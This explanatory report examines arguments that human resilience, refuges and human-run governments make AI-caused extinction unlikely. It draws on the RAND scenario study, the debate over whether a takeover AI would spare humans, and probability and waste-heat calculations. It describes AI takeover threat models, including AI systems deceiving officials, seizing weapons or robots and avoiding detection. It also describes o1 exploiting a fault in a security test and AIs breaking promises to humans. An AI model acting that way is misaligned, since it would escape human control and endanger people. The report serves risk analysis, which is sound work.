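# Human resilience, refuges and human-run governments as arguments against AI extinction risk

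## What the three arguments claim

In its simplest form, a common reply to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction is that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for AI to wipe them out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, presented this in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) as a hypothesis that he and two colleagues had tried to prove wrong.

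People inside and outside the field have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and hundreds of AI researchers have signed a statement that ranks this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways writers think it could happen. People might use AI, through malice or by accident, to release something lethal. Or AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human survival and resist correction. The second route usually involves an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world's main decisions and resources against human wishes, whether or not people die.

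Doubters give three reasons to think humanity would survive: people are resilient, some places would escape a disaster that hit most others, and people still run governments. The first two arguments are mostly about whether anyone would survive a disaster. The third is about whether AI could take control in the first place. Someone can consistently think that a takeover is likely but would leave millions of survivors, or that it is very unlikely but would kill everyone.

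### The arguments as premises and conclusions

Swoboda and colleagues write out popular objections as numbered premises, without claiming that any one critic holds all the steps. Doing the same is useful here because each of the three arguments has a premise that people seldom state.

Resilience is the capacity of people and institutions to absorb a shock, adapt and recover. The argument from it runs:

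1. Extinction requires the death of every human being.
2. More than eight billion people live in almost every climate, and they change how they live when conditions change.
3. Nothing within an AI's reach would kill all of them before some had adapted.
4. So AI will not cause extinction.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, gives the usual evidence for human resilience: humans have survived every disaster so far, and many people survive in careful models of nuclear war. It cites a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who thought the difficulty of killing nearly everyone was perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI. All this is good evidence that people adapt, but much weaker evidence about what a future AI could do, which the conclusion depends on.

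A refuge is a place or community likely to survive a catastrophe that destroys most others, through isolation, self-sufficiency or preparation. The argument from refuges runs:

1. A catastrophe ruins many places at once when they all depend on the same thing.
2. Some communities, ecosystems and institutions do not depend on it.
3. At least one of those communities could feed itself and raise children without outside help for as long as it had to.
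4. So some people would survive.

This argument works for failures that spread through systems that many communities depend on, but it hardly applies to an attacker who searches for survivors. For example, farmers in a valley who save their own seed are protected if the commercial seed trade collapses, but not if an army invades.

A human-run government is one in which people hold the offices and also make the decisions that take effect. The argument from it runs:

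1. To take over, AI systems would need what governments command, such as armed forces, money and power grids.
2. People run those governments.
3. These people would notice an attempt, refuse to cooperate and stop it in time.
4. So a takeover would fail.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a closely related argument, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The weak point is the claim that people will notice a problem and stop it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) respond to the objection that humans will remain in control. They say that control in practice requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. An official may approve a decision that she cannot evaluate, and an agency may keep the legal right to switch off a system that it can no longer do without. They grant that aviation,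 nuclear energy and medicine all developed working safety institutions, and they treat this as a real reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe, but institutions can improve and still fall behind what they regulate.

People often pair the argument about governments with one about diverse defences, in which many AI systems from different developers would hold each other in check. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) find a version of this argument in the public remarks of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to keep a decisive lead.

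### Refuges outside a monoculture

A monoculture is reliance on one variety, supplier, design or model, so that a single cause can make everything fail at once. A correlated failure is one in which many systems fail together because they share a weakness. This report uses "non-monoculture refuge", which is not an established technical term, to mean a community, ecosystem or institution that does not rely on the crops, supplies, software or authority whose failure would ruin the rest.

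A place can only be a refuge from particular failures. For example, a remote island might live on its own fish but run its water plant on software that a foreign company updates. It would be a refuge from crop disease, but not from a corrupted update. Remoteness alone does not determine whether a place is a refuge. An island that imports its rice and diesel is part of the monoculture, while a farming district near a large city may be outside it if it has its own seed, wells and tools.

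Shared dependence can also be hard to see. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one flaw can cause failures in several sectors at once. Even models that different developers built separately may process information in similar ways and share vulnerabilities. A hospital that changes its AI supplier may therefore still be exposed to some of the same flaws. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that the number of apparently separate safeguards matters less than what they all depend on.

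Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms because of a quick analogy with crops. Their main example is hiring. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten go without whether the firms share one algorithm or use ninety different ones, so diversity only changes which ten. That result depends on the number of jobs being fixed, whereas the number of people who survive a disaster is not. A blight that destroys one variety of wheat, for example, leaves more food where farmers also planted others. The crop analogy therefore fits refuges better than it fits hiring. But whether variety helps depends on how the harm works, so someone has to show that it helps for each kind of harm.

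### Extinction, collapse, takeover and disempowerment

Four outcomes need separate names.

- Extinction: no living humans remain. (Some forecasting studies set the line at fewer than 5,000 survivors.)
- Civilizational collapse: the loss of states, industry and trade on a world scale, which may or may not lead to recovery.
- AI takeover: AI systems gain control over the world's main decisions and resources against human wishes, whether or not people die.
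- Permanent disempowerment: people survive but lose for good any real influence over their future.

Writers on both sides of the debate blur these distinctions. Swoboda and colleagues point to an article by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that seems to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, and they find that critics of the field also switch between similar terms. They propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction, while Sienicki and Sienicki use it for a range of outcomes that includes irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Two people who quote a figure for existential risk may therefore be estimating different events.

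The central point of Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions is that collapse does not imply extinction. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Populations are spread out, some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure, and people can adapt after their institutions have gone. An account of how AI might wreck the world's institutions therefore explains extinction only if it includes a further mechanism that reaches the remaining people. This logical point needs no data. It puts a burden of proof on anyone who predicts extinction but leaves open whether they can meet it. Even if there are survivors on a given date, their descendants may later die out.

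Conversely, extinction would necessarily end every human state. But a collapse need not come first, because something that killed people fast enough could cause extinction while states were still functioning.

AI takeover and human extinction could each happen without the other. An AI in control might let people live. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources that such an AI would have. In a 2024 comment on *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, called literal extinction unlikely even after a takeover. Conversely, a small group of people who used AI to make a lethal pathogen might kill everyone without any AI being in control.

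Humans could also recover from a takeover, in which case their disempowerment would not be permanent. Permanent disempowerment could happen without a takeover if people willingly handed over one decision after another until they could not take them back. Neither outcome requires collapse, since factories and power stations might run better than ever.

### Splitting the probability

A rule of probability keeps the question of control apart from the question of survival:

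P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover) + P(extinction without takeover)

The vertical bar means "given", so the middle quantity is the chance of extinction if a takeover happens. Only extinctions that AI helps cause count here, so the last term excludes asteroids but includes misuse of AI by people and failed takeover attempts. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a failed attempt might also kill many people.

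Sienicki and Sienicki use the same split with a civilization-scale catastrophe in place of the takeover. They stress that it does not assume the events are independent, that anyone who drops the last term must argue that it is zero, and that the formula does not explain how the events would happen. All the terms must also refer to the same period. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that control, once lost, would probably stay lost, which would give an AI as long as it needed to cause human extinction. If so, the chance of extinction could be small within ten years of a takeover but large within a thousand.

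There is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. The numbers below are invented and only show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | P(takeover) | P(extinction given takeover) | P(extinction without takeover) | P(extinction) | P(takeover with survivors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 25% | 1% | 6% | 15% |
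| Refuges halve the chance of extinction after a takeover | 20% | 12.5% | 1% | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Governments and diverse defences halve the chance of takeover | 10% | 25% | 1% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Resilience lowers both | 16% | 20% | 1% | 4.2% | 12.8% |

The starting risk of extinction is 20% of 25%, or 5%, plus the extra 1%, which makes 6%. Better refuges would cut this to 3.5%, and so would better governments and defences. Refuges leave a takeover as likely as before and raise the chance that people live on under AI control from 15% to 17.5%. Better governments and defences make a takeover less likely, which halves that chance to 7.5%. On these figures, a person who cares only about extinction has no reason to prefer one to the other, but a person who also minds permanent disempowerment has a strong reason to prefer better governments and defences, because people can survive a takeover and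 still lose all say in the future.

For simplicity, the table leaves out that refuges could also lower the last term, since an isolated community might outlast a pathogen that people released.

Resilience can deter a takeover, because an AI that weighed its prospects might not attempt one that would probably fail. The difficulty of killing everyone would not in itself deter an AI that could hold power with a billion people still alive. Resilience deters only so far as survivors could resist, rebuild and take back control, which would require working communications and agreed authority as well as supplies. But survivors who could do this would also be a threat to the AI. The Redwood Research post lists keeping power among the reasons an AI might kill large numbers of people, so the same capacity that makes a takeover less attractive to attempt could make a successful one deadlier.

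### What evidence can settle

Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse the arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, in more than 9,000 pairs. Of the root disagreements, 40.1% concerned causes, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% present facts and 11.1% values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually capabilities will arrive and whether a catastrophic failure would be recoverable. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, but according to Koçak and colleagues, a separate project in which opposing experts argued with each other for months reached much the same result. Evidence about today's AI will probably not settle the dispute unless it is also evidence about causal mechanisms.

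Four kinds of evidence bear on the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover. Scenario studies can check whether a given method would kill everyone, but only for methods the analysts thought of. History shows how populations survived plagues, famines and conquest, but it includes few deliberate attempts to find every survivor. Models of islands and food stocks can estimate how many people might survive a global disaster, assuming nobody is hunting them. How far AI systems depend on human labour affects whether an AI could keep operating without people.

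Three kinds of evidence bear on the chance of takeover. Experiments can measure whether different AI models fail on the same inputs. Political history includes cases in which officials kept real power and cases in which they kept only the title. Incidents in which AI systems acted without authorisation show how quickly people notice and respond, but only for systems of that capability. Forecasters have estimated every term in the formula, but their estimates are informed opinion, and there is no past human extinction to check them against.

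## Theoretical arguments about survival after a takeover

Once AI systems had taken control, they might have little reason to kill everyone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports this argument from forecasters, who pointed out that large populations already live in remote and harsh places where they could survive a nuclear or biological attack. An AI might then leave survivors such as a few thousand herders on a high plateau alone because, unlike armies and governments, they could not threaten it.

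One argument is that an AI would stop killing survivors before everyone was dead, because the effort would eventually exceed the benefit. As survivors become fewer and more scattered, each remaining group is harder to find. The AI also gains less by killing them, because a small group without industry can do little harm. If an AI can gain control with few deaths, as some takeover scenarios assume, it might never start hunting down survivors.

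However, the explainer from AISafety.info adds that remote groups would be safe only as long as they did not start rebuilding civilization. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real rival to the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill people than to monitor them forever while they tried to get around the monitoring.

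A commenter on the post replied that several AI guards for each human would use few resources compared with keeping that human alive, and that the guards would be copies of machines the AI already used elsewhere. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

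These replies weaken the reason Soares gives for an AI to kill everyone, but they also undermine the argument from incentives. An AI with the resources to guard every human forever can also find every human. The effort of searching protects remote people only from an AI with few machines, which is also the kind that survivors threaten most. A secure AI with ample resources might still spare remote people, but only because it had no reason to kill them.

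### Death as a side effect

An AI could also kill people without having a reason to. Humans, for example, have wiped out other species by clearing their habitats, usually without meaning to. AISafety.info argues that an AI in uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially, doubling it much faster than human economies have doubled. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius and immunity limits a pandemic, but industry can keep spreading until it runs short of matter or energy. Long before then, it might scorch the Earth with waste heat, capture the Sun's light or break up the planet for raw materials.

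In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) give a more general version, the Human Fragility Argument, which is about what they call prepotent AI. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Prepotent AI need not be more intelligent than people. A virus can kill a large animal just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that replicated fast enough might overwhelm civilization in a similar way.

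People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, clean enough air and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. So a large change in these conditions could make the Earth deadly to humans without harming the machines that caused it. Critch and Krueger think that each particular way this could happen is unlikely, but that there are so many ways that one could well happen.

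Suppose, for illustration, that human survival depends on ten conditions and that an AI has a 5% chance of ruining each. If the ten chances are independent, the chance that it ruins at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But they would probably not be independent, because an AI that took care to preserve the oxygen would probably preserve the water too. If a single decision settled all ten, the chance would be 5%. The number of conditions therefore matters less than whether anything keeps the AI from pushing them beyond what humans can survive.

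Critch and Krueger conclude only that humanity would probably not survive a prepotent AI if nobody tried to make it safe. They compare an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI with an arbitrarily generated planet, which people would almost certainly be unable to live on. Much of their argument rests on this comparison, which is open to challenge because developers do not pick AI systems at random. Any such system would also start on a planet that already suits humans, and would only have to leave intact the conditions people need. Critch and Krueger accept that the risk depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, and they leave open how much would be enough.

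The most likely states of the Earth are not necessarily deadly, even if most possible states are. For a deadly state to be likely, some process would have to push the Earth far from its present state and not stop in time. Industrial growth could do this.

### How much growth would overheat the Earth

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts (W), which is about 0.04 W per square metre over the Earth's surface of about 510 trillion square metres. The Earth absorbs about 240 W of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. Ten doublings of energy use would multiply waste heat by 1,024, to about 40 W per square metre, a sixth of the absorbed sunlight.

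In the long run a planet has to radiate as much energy as it receives, and what it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at about 255 kelvin (−18 °C). The ground is warmer than this because the atmosphere traps heat. With F watts of extra heat per square metre, the new temperature would be:

T = 255 × ((240 + F) / 240)^(1/4)

For F = 40 this gives 265 kelvin, a warming of 10 °C.

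| Doublings | Energy use | Heat per square metre | Warming if the atmosphere stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 640 TW | 1.3 W | 0.3 °C |
| 7 | 2,560 TW | 5 W | 1.3 °C |
| 10 | about 20,000 TW | 40 W | 10 °C |
| 12 | about 82,000 TW | 160 W | 35 °C |

The real warming would probably be greater. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. For small changes, such feedbacks double or triple the warming. The same ratio might not hold for a change as large as 40 W, but if it did, ten doublings would warm the Earth by 20 to 30 °C.

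At 2% growth a year, energy use doubles every 35 years, so ten doublings would take 350 years. If an AI's industry doubled every year, ten doublings would take ten years.

Warming of 10 °C or more would ruin farming in most places where people now grow food, and the hottest and most humid regions would become deadly for anyone without cooling. Mountains and polar coasts might stay habitable for longer, though they have little good soil. After twelve doublings, few if any places on the surface would be fit for people. An underground shelter could last only as long as its occupants kept the cooling machinery running. Every refuge depends on the climate, even an island with its own seed, wells and fishing boats.

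The calculation assumes that the energy does not come from sunlight the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Nuclear fission, fusion and power beamed down from space all fit. Solar panels on the ground mostly do not, because the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground. But panels on this scale would leave nowhere to farm. Roughly 190 W of sunlight reaches each square metre of the surface on average, and a panel that converts 20% of it yields about 38 W. To supply 40 W per square metre, the AI would have to cover the whole planet, including the oceans.

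Growth might also stop early enough for people in refuges to survive. Another commenter on Soares's post objected that real growth follows S-shaped curves, and that limits on energy, materials and cooling would slow an AI down too. People in refuges would hardly notice the waste heat from five doublings, but the heat from twelve would probably kill them. An AI could also put its heavy industry in space, where the heat would not warm the Earth, but it would do so for humans' sake only if it cared about them.

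### Whether an AI would choose to spare people

A powerful AI would probably give up very little by sparing humanity. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Keeping the Earth livable would mainly slow the AI down, and he thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Because the sacrifice would be so small, even a very weak preference about humans, for or against, would determine what happened to them. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people readily spend far more than that to protect the environment or avoid the deaths of strangers.

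Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, attacks a cruder claim, that an AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Suppose that an AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the whole Sun. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. The Earth's share of the Sun's output is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

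πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in metres. The AI would lose about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its energy by leaving the gap. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could afford to give away $77, but he does not give it to everyone who would like it, because he would also have to want to.

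Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that humans could pay for their sunlight through trade. By the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. But the law takes for granted that both countries go on existing. It does not guarantee that a horse is worth its hay once there are cars, or that people could produce more of what an AI wants with the Earth's sunlight than the AI could. (An AI that still needed human workers would have a reason to keep some people alive for a time.)

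An AI might be content with much less than all the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that companies make more money from AI systems that pursue hard problems tenaciously, so they will keep replacing the easygoing ones. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, and o1 exploited a second fault in the test to start it and get the answer. This is evidence of persistence in an assigned task, but only weak evidence that an AI would gather energy without limit. Still, one AI that wanted unlimited energy could be enough to take all the sunlight. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, points out that if several AIs shared power and only some wanted fast industrial growth, the growth would happen anyway unless the others coordinated with them or fought them.

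None of this refutes Christiano. Yudkowsky himself calculates that running every living human body, at 100 W each, would take 800 gigawatts. This is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing the food would take far more. He is right that an AI wouldn't keep humans alive just because doing so took few resources, but Christiano argues that when so few are needed, even a weak reason is enough. The question is whether an AI that had seized power against human wishes would have such a reason.

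Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. When Christiano pressed him, he conceded that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. But he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, and he would not count that as sparing anyone. *Niceness is unnatural* supports this expectation by arguing that human kindness is full of particular details, which a very different mind would fill in differently.

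Christiano answered that preferences form in messy ways, and that he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology on which anyone could be confident that an AI would not care at all. Another commenter suggested that an AI shaped by human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI might have no wish for humans to exist, but it would leave existing humans alone. This would protect actual people better than a fondness for humanity would, because replacing someone with an imitation violates their boundaries. The fact that AI systems learn from human writing gives this hope some support, but nobody knows whether such a norm would survive many rounds of an AI redesigning itself.

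Greenblatt roughly estimates that, given a takeover, there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. It might not be enough if the AI were so impatient that a month's delay mattered, if several AIs were racing each other, or if the AI never acted on such a small priority. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough.

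After allowing for stronger concern and slower growth, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5% for killing to gain or keep power, for a total of around 25%. He counts only extinctions within 300 years of the takeover.

A reader who accepted this reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5% lowers the 70% estimate to 10%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on this one premise, and neither man had data for it. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

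Slight concern for humans would also do little to protect people who got in the way of a struggle for power. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A few days' delay to spare people would hardly matter to a civilization that will last for billions of years, but it could decide a war between two rivals. On his view, AIs as a group would give up little by sparing people, but any one of them might have to give up too much.

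An AI that kept people alive might still destroy the places where they live. According to Greenblatt, an AI that cared only a little about humans might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. They would survive because the AI chose to save them, and neither their remoteness nor their adaptability would have helped.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction. *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone*, a review in Psychology Today, drew on the answers of four chatbots and judged that the least plausible step in the argument was AIs coming to want a world without people. The chatbots were trained on much the same text, so their answers are not independent. More importantly, people could die from waste heat even if no AI wanted them gone. Greenblatt makes a better objection.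 He agrees that AIs with full power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone, but he does not think anyone can be nearly certain that they would lack such a motive.

### Whether people could strike a bargain

People could try to give an indifferent AI a reason to spare them. For example, they might agree not to shut down a young AI if it promised to look after humanity once it became powerful. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the 2025 book, argues that the AI would break the promise, because it probably would not value honesty for its own sake and nobody could punish it once it was a superintelligence.

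Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could make binding deals if each could examine how the other makes decisions. MIRI researchers studied a simple case in which programs that could read each other's code played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code differs.

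Humans cannot read an AI well enough to tell whether it would keep its word. This is a strong argument against trusting an AI that keeps promises only when doing so benefits it, but a weaker one against trusting an AI that has learned to value honesty. According to the supplement, weaker AIs may keep their promises, but the habit is likely to break down as they become superintelligent.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a bargain that does not rely on a promise from the AI. If humanity, or a civilization like it, builds a superintelligence that shares its goals and then settles much of the universe, that civilization could run many simulations of worlds where an AI has just taken over. It would give ten real planets to any simulated AI that spared its humans and permanently committed itself to leaving them free. An AI that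 took over our world could not be sure whether it was in one of these simulations.

An AI that spares people loses one planet, the Earth, if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation. Let p be the chance that it is in such a simulation. If the AI values every planet equally, it should spare people when 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 (about 9%).

Matolcsi answers several objections that Soares made to similar schemes. Soares suspects that humanity's failure may be so close to inevitable that very few versions of history contain anyone able to carry out such a scheme. Matolcsi replies that the count can start 200 years ago rather than today, and that many more histories might have gone well from there. Soares also doubts that people in the histories that went well would choose to use their resources this way. Matolcsi replies that a few willing people would be enough, and says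 he would be one of them.

The bargain depends on the AI committing before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. If it could secretly find out first, an AI in the real world would gain nothing by sparing anyone. Matolcsi also admits that the plan does not guarantee protection, because the violence of the takeover could be especially deadly.

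## The RAND scenario study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether an AI trying to kill everyone could succeed. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity, then tried to describe one.

Vermeer explained the method in Scientific American. The team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) assumed that an AI was trying to cause extinction and asked only whether it could succeed. They chose three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. For each one, they worked out what the AI would have to do and whether anyone would survive. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

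Vermeer doubted that forecasts of extinction are very useful to policymakers. Human extinction would require events that are unprecedented or have been very improbable in the past, so studying it involves deep uncertainty, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species*. A scenario study lays out a series of steps that experts can check one at a time, instead of giving a single probability.

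The test could refute the hypothesis but not confirm it. One convincing scenario would show that AI is an extinction threat, but a fourth scenario might be convincing even if the first three are not. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario that only might kill everyone does not refute it.

### Nuclear war

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (a long cooling caused by soot that blocks sunlight) would probably leave survivors. People are too scattered for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. But humans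 might die out under milder conditions than the dinosaurs did, so climate and crop models of nuclear war are a better guide to how many people could still eat.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the RAND team thought AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately give AI a role in the decision, an AI might deceive the people who decide, or it might gain unauthorised control of the systems. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes the RAND report as saying that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", though that could change.

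The safeguards affect the chance of a nuclear war but not the number of survivors, which depends on the warheads, the climate and the food supply, no matter who starts the war. If AI systems became better at deceiving officers or breaking into military networks, nuclear war would become more likely but not much deadlier.

Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in The Lancet that seems to contradict RAND. According to the study, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI are extinction threats this century, though both are unlikely to cause extinction. The study calls the harm an "apocalypse", a word that can also describe a war with many survivors.

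### Pathogens

The team did not rule out extinction by pathogens, but could not decide whether it was a likely risk. Vermeer thought an attacker could probably kill nearly everyone who became infected, and could spread the infection around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger. An AI would then have to find these communities and kill the people in them some other way.

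An AI would need either human helpers or capable robots for the physical work. In its reply to the study, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that an AI could hire people or persuade them to help. The need for robots may also become less of an obstacle. A separate RAND paper on robotics raised the possibility that a single software update could put millions of robots in the service of a hostile AI.

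Experts disagree about how hard the biology would be. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a researcher into doing the work. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the work would more likely fail, because every step has to happen in the right order and the right conditions. He says that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. An AI could make up for a low success rate by trying many times, but each attempt would give people another chance to notice.

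### Geoengineering

Geoengineering is the deliberate alteration of the climate. Vermeer does not think ordinary climate change would cause extinction, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move to cooler places, if necessary to the poles. But industry can produce greenhouse gases that are much more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for people to live, so refuges would not help.

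The RAND study called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable, but said it was unclear what part AI would play. That matters because the hypothesis is about AI, and the gases would be just as deadly if people released them. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide both the purpose of that production and its effects. The scenario would count against the hypothesis if AI made this feasible for someone who could not otherwise do it. If a determined state could do it just as well without AI, the scenario would show that humanity is vulnerable, but not that AI is the threat.

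### The arithmetic of survival

Vermeer points out that even an extremely lethal pathogen would leave many people alive. If it infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99% of them, the number of survivors would be:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

He thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Some forecasting studies use a threshold of 5,000 survivors. To reach it, an attacker would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity, leaving about one person in 1.6 million (8 billion divided by 5,000). A pathogen that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000 people alive, 160 times the threshold.

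The calculation also assumes that everyone becomes infected. If 1% of people never catch the disease, those 80 million people survive, along with another 792,000 who recover from it. Even a pathogen that killed every infected person would leave the 80 million alive. Beyond a certain point, an attacker gains very little from a deadlier pathogen, and the outcome depends on whether anyone avoids infection.

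It would be a mistake to conclude from the 800,000 that extinction is practically impossible. That would follow if each person had a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving, as in a lottery where every ticket has its own draw. The number of survivors would then almost certainly fall within a few thousand of 800,000. (The standard deviation is the square root of 8 billion × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 900.)

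But one person's survival is not independent of another's. Neighbours catch the same infection, eat from the same stores and rely on the same doctors. In an extreme case, there might be a 99% chance that nobody survives and a 1% chance that 80 million people do. Each person still has on average a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving, and the expected number of survivors is still 800,000, but the chance of extinction is 99%. Estimating the chance of extinction therefore requires knowing how people's chances of survival are linked, as well as the average death rate.

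These connections can also help survivors recover. If each person's survival were independent of everyone else's, a village of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of having any survivors, and most survivors would have lost everyone they knew. An island that kept the infection out would still have its families, boats and skills, so 5,000 people there might recover more easily than a much larger number scattered around the world.

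### Threats in combination

According to the RAND study, a capable attacker might use several methods together. A less lethal pathogen could still contribute to extinction if another weapon killed the survivors. How much the combination adds depends on who survives each threat.

Suppose a pathogen leaves 80 million people alive, and a later attack would kill 99% of people chosen at random. These figures are invented.

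| How the two threats are related | Share of the survivors killed by the later attack | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving the pathogen makes no difference to surviving the attack | 99% | 800,000 |
| The same remote communities escape both | 0% | 80 million |
| The attacker aims at the survivors | 99.99% | 8,000 |

Multiplying the two survival rates gives the right answer only in the top row. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that multiplying the chances of avoiding extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment is not generally valid, because these outcomes may overlap or share causes. Remoteness protects people from many disasters, so combined accidents may kill fewer people than multiplication suggests. A deliberate attacker may kill more, because they can choose the later attack to target the remaining survivors.

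The RAND study says there could be a high risk of extinction even if enough people survived to recover, because a much smaller humanity without its old institutions would be less able to withstand a natural disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that the survivors had a 1% chance of dying out in each decade. Over 300 years, the chance would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The risk per decade should fall as the population grew and spread, so much would depend on the first few decades.

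### The four capabilities

The team concluded that an AI's attempt at extinction would fail unless the AI had all four of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

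Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Developers are already trying to make AI systems more autonomous and have observed systems capable of scheming and deception.

A list of four requirements can make the danger seem smaller than it is. If each had a 50% chance of being met and the chances were independent, the chance of an AI meeting all four would be about 6%. But the last three would probably be met together. An AI that was very good at persuasion could persuade people to give it control of physical systems, and with enough control it could have machines built to replace its maintainers. If one advance let an AI meet all four requirements, the chance would be 50%.

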